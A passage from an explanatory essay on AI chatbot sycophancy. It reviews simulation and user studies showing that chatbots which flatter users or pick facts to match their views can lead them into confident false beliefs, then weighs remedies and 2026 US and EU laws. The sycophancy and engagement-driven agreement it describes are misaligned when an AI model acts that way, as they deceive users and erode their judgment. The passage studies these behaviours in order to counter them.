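*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether people who know about the bias would discount it. The paper simulates users who follow the rules of probability perfectly. Each user starts undecided on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds she states an opinion, and the surer she is of a view, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot looks at two facts, each of which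 points to the truth 60% of the time, and tells her about one of them. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent something.

When the chatbot always did this and users suspected nothing, half of them became at least 99% sure of a falsehood. Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies, restricting the chatbot to facts and telling users that it might be sycophantic. Each reduced the number of users who were misled, but even with both in place, more users were misled than with an impartial chatbot.

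True facts can mislead because the chatbot chooses among them. If the user states the false opinion, an impartial chatbot gives her a misleading fact 40% of the time. A sycophantic but truthful chatbot can find one unless both facts point to the truth:

1 − 0.6² = 64%

An unsuspecting user multiplies the odds she gives the falsehood by 1.5 for each misleading fact she hears and divides them by 1.5 for each helpful one. If she starts out 50% confident in the falsehood and hears 12 more misleading facts than helpful ones, her confidence rises to over 99%.

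Users who knew about the bias quickly noticed when a chatbot invented support for almost everything they said, and stopped trusting it. They were more vulnerable to moderate sycophancy. A chatbot that told them only selected truths was also more dangerous to them than one that invented support, because its bias was harder to detect.

The remaining risk to informed users is small in this model. When a perfect reasoner who understands her source is 99% sure of something, she is wrong no more than about 1% of the time. So, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible, no more than about 1% of informed users can become that sure of a falsehood. Chandra and colleagues argue that small rates still matter, and quote Sam Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". The model shows that careful reasoning is not a complete defence, but it can't be used to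 estimate how many real users would be misled, because its simulated users consult only the chatbot and reason better than real people.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, which give evidence of how a supportive chatbot affects users after they talk to it. People had one conversation about a personal problem with either a supportive or a neutral chatbot. Those who had talked to the supportive chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem. They also felt less need to discuss it further. These effects were about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations.

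In the three-week study, the reduction in satisfaction with real-life social interactions was similarly small, at 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers had registered this measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs confirmation. People with the supportive chatbot didn't spend less time with others or feel less understood by them. But they felt better understood by the people in their lives than by their chatbot by only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group.

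The effects were no stronger among people with few social ties or high trust in AI, so protecting only the most vulnerable users would leave out most of the people affected. But people felt better after talking to the supportive chatbot, and the study doesn't establish that they were worse off overall.

The evidence of harm to third parties is weaker than it first appears. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a supportive chatbot didn't lead people to blame the other person in a conflict any more than a neutral one did. Part of the difference that Cheng, Lee and colleagues found may therefore exist because the critical chatbot made people more apologetic. The effect on political views also looks modest. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that Rathje and colleagues' validating chatbot made people's views 2.7 percentage points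 more extreme, while ordinary GPT-4o had no significant effect.

For ordinary users, the experiments found small average effects on feelings and attitudes, and a larger effect on what people learned from an unfamiliar task. They can't rule out rare but severe harm. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 reported cases in which people came to hold outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. The evidence of harm is strongest for mistaken beliefs, which are also the least controversial reason to intervene.

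### Measures and the causes they address

More competition would do little to reduce sycophancy if users enjoy agreement. If users mistake agreement for accuracy, competition would help only where they can check the answers. It works best when the cause is one company's aims or errors, because users who dislike the result can switch to another provider. Regulators could make switching easier by requiring providers to let users take their saved conversations with them. But switching doesn't help if all providers have the same fault because they train their models in similar ways.

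Warnings are a remedy for mistakes, and they worked well in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. But real users react less predictably. In earlier studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted it. One already thought it was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way", so a warning would have told this person nothing new.

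Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that personality settings would do much, because most of their participants chose the supportive chatbot after trying two alternatives. But 45% chose one of the alternatives, and a setting would help people like them. The participants also chose right after a conversation, and people might choose differently if they set the chatbot's manner in advance and had to wait a day before a change took effect.

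The default probably matters more than the options, since most people never open the settings menu. A candid default would protect users with no strong preference and let the rest choose more agreement. If many users chose more agreement, that would be good evidence of demand.

Published sycophancy tests would help users who want accurate advice find it and help providers notice unintended sycophancy. OpenAI had no such test in its launch process when it released the April 2025 update. A single score would be misleading, though, because a model can rank well on one form of sycophancy and badly on another. Companies might also train their models to do well only on the test. And if users like agreement, some might use the ranking to find the most agreeable chatbot.

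Providers could change what training rewards by asking users to rate advice after they have found out how it worked, or by paying experts to check answers. Either change should reduce the sycophancy that comes from users' ratings, whether users like agreement or mistake it for quality. Users who had mistaken agreement for quality would get better advice and have a reason to stay, but some of those who liked agreement would move to a rival unless every provider had to make the same change. New ratings would do less about sycophancy from other sources, such as training on the answers of older models.

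Limits on engagement targets would address sycophancy that results from commercial strategy. If OpenAI couldn't have used return visits to choose between versions of ChatGPT, it would have had less reason to release the version called HH. Such limits can't correct an accident in training, and they only partly offset users' tastes, since thumbs-up ratings and subscriptions would still favour agreeable answers. They could also discourage useful improvements, because people return more often to a chatbot that gives better answers.

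Liability makes providers pay for some of the harm that their chatbots cause. To see its effect when demand is the whole cause, suppose a provider's loss of revenue per user is g times the squared distance between its level of agreement and the users' ideal point. Suppose also that each percentage point of agreement adds h to the damages it expects to pay. Its most profitable level is then:

level = ideal point − h / (2g)

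If the ideal point is 62%, g is 1 cent and h is 10 cents, the provider chooses 57%. If users care only a quarter as much about agreement, so that g is 0.25 cents, it chooses 42%. Liability therefore reduces sycophancy even when users want it, and most when users hardly react. Liability also gives a provider whose chatbot is sycophantic by accident a reason to look for the fault.

Lawsuits would miss some of the harm from sycophancy because courts need an identifiable injury. A family may be able to trace a suicide to a series of conversations, but a user can't sue for becoming slightly less satisfied with their friends. A provider that fears lawsuits might also refuse to discuss personal problems, or give discouraging answers to be safe.

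Liability and better rating methods can work under either cause if they apply to all the large providers. Candid defaults can too, if users don't change them. Whether the other measures work depends more on the cause.

| Measure | If users like agreement | If users mistake agreement for quality | If the provider's aims or methods are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competition | Little or no reduction | Helps where users can check answers | Helps unless rivals share the fault |
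| Warnings | Little effect | Help, but some users are still misled | Little direct effect |
| User settings | Help those who want candour | Little effect | Help if the settings really change the model |
| Candid default | Helps until users change it | Helps | Helps |
| Published sycophancy tests | Little effect; may attract some users to agreeable models | Help users choose | Help to expose unintended sycophancy |
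| Different rating methods | Reduce it, but a provider acting alone loses users | Reduce it and improve advice | Reduce it if ratings are the source |
| Limits on engagement targets | Reduce the incentive to supply it | Reduce the incentive to supply it | Work against a strategy, not an accident |
| Liability | Reduces it where harm is provable | Reduces it where harm is provable | Reduces it where harm is provable |

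### The law in December 2026

Most state chatbot laws in the US deal with what users know. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve states that passed laws on companion chatbots in 2026, all of which require reminders that the user is talking to an AI. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that an earlier California law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose that a chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Users whom the provider knows to be minors must also get a reminder to take a break every three hours. The disclosure rule presumes that users mistake the chatbot for a human. It does not address the mistaken belief that a chatbot is impartial, and none of these duties limits how much a chatbot agrees with its users.

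California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Most of its duties begin in July 2027. Providers must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with anyone under 18, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). They must also assess risks before a release and submit to independent audits. By default, children can use a provider's companion chatbots for no more than two hours a day, and memory of earlier conversations is off. Only a parent can change these settings. Children harmed by a violation, or their parents, can sue.

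Despite its name, the law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it probably applies to some general-purpose assistants. But its wording on flattery covers only some forms of sycophancy. A chatbot might comply if it never praised a teenager but gave him only arguments for what he already wanted to do. The memory rule may do more against sycophancy, because Jain and colleagues found that memory made several models less likely to find fault with a user.

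Adam's Law works whether users' demand or providers' choices cause sycophancy. It makes providers responsible for their chatbots' behaviour without requiring proof that they intended it, and it lets parents overrule what children want. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI took part in the negotiations and supported the result. If young users do like flattery, a company that cuts it loses fewer of them when the law also binds its rivals than it would by acting alone.

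New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on October 28, 2026, that explicitly mentions sycophancy. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and bars AI companions from producing outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" if the user is under 18, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild. The January draft, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covered only outputs that put flattery or sycophancy above the user's safety. The final version drops this condition and doesn't define how much praise is too much, according to Popular AI's *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (2026).

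In its *Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), the technology industry's trade association, CCIA, objected to "vague and subjective definitions". Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, who similarly asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Sycophancy researchers would struggle to answer her question because they disagree about which behaviours count. The state attorney general can issue regulations and may have to decide which behaviours are prohibited.

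Parts of the New York law presume that providers are following a commercial strategy. The law also bans outputs that optimize engagement at the expense of safety protections. Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness to keep young users talking. California's legislature made a similar claim in the findings of its 2025 *Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act*, which the governor vetoed. It criticized companion chatbots for being "always available and consistently affirming" and said some of their features were intentionally designed to prolong use.

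Both new laws protect only children, whose preferences governments override in many other areas, so they avoid the hardest question, which is whether to override the preferences of adults. Adults in New York can still have a flattering chatbot, but the provider must first check their age. The laws may face a federal challenge. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. The ABA Journal reports that the order set up an AI litigation task force in the Justice Department.

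State attorneys general are also using older consumer protection laws. In December 2025 dozens of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies, asking them to test their models for sycophantic and delusional outputs. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' claims that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Prosecutors called this a reckless pursuit of profit, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

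The states' argument is about providers' choices, but evidence of user demand could help either side. OpenAI could cite the test in which users preferred HH to show that it gave people what they wanted, and the states could cite it to show that OpenAI knew an agreeable chatbot would bring people back.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure the effects of companion chatbots on children and how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC uses such orders to gather information, and they don't imply that the companies broke the law.

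Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities because of age or disability with similar results. Both bans cover harmful effects as well as harmful aims, and users' enjoyment of the conversation is no defence. But "purposefully" fits a deliberate strategy better than a by-product of training, and most everyday sycophancy would probably fall short of significant harm.
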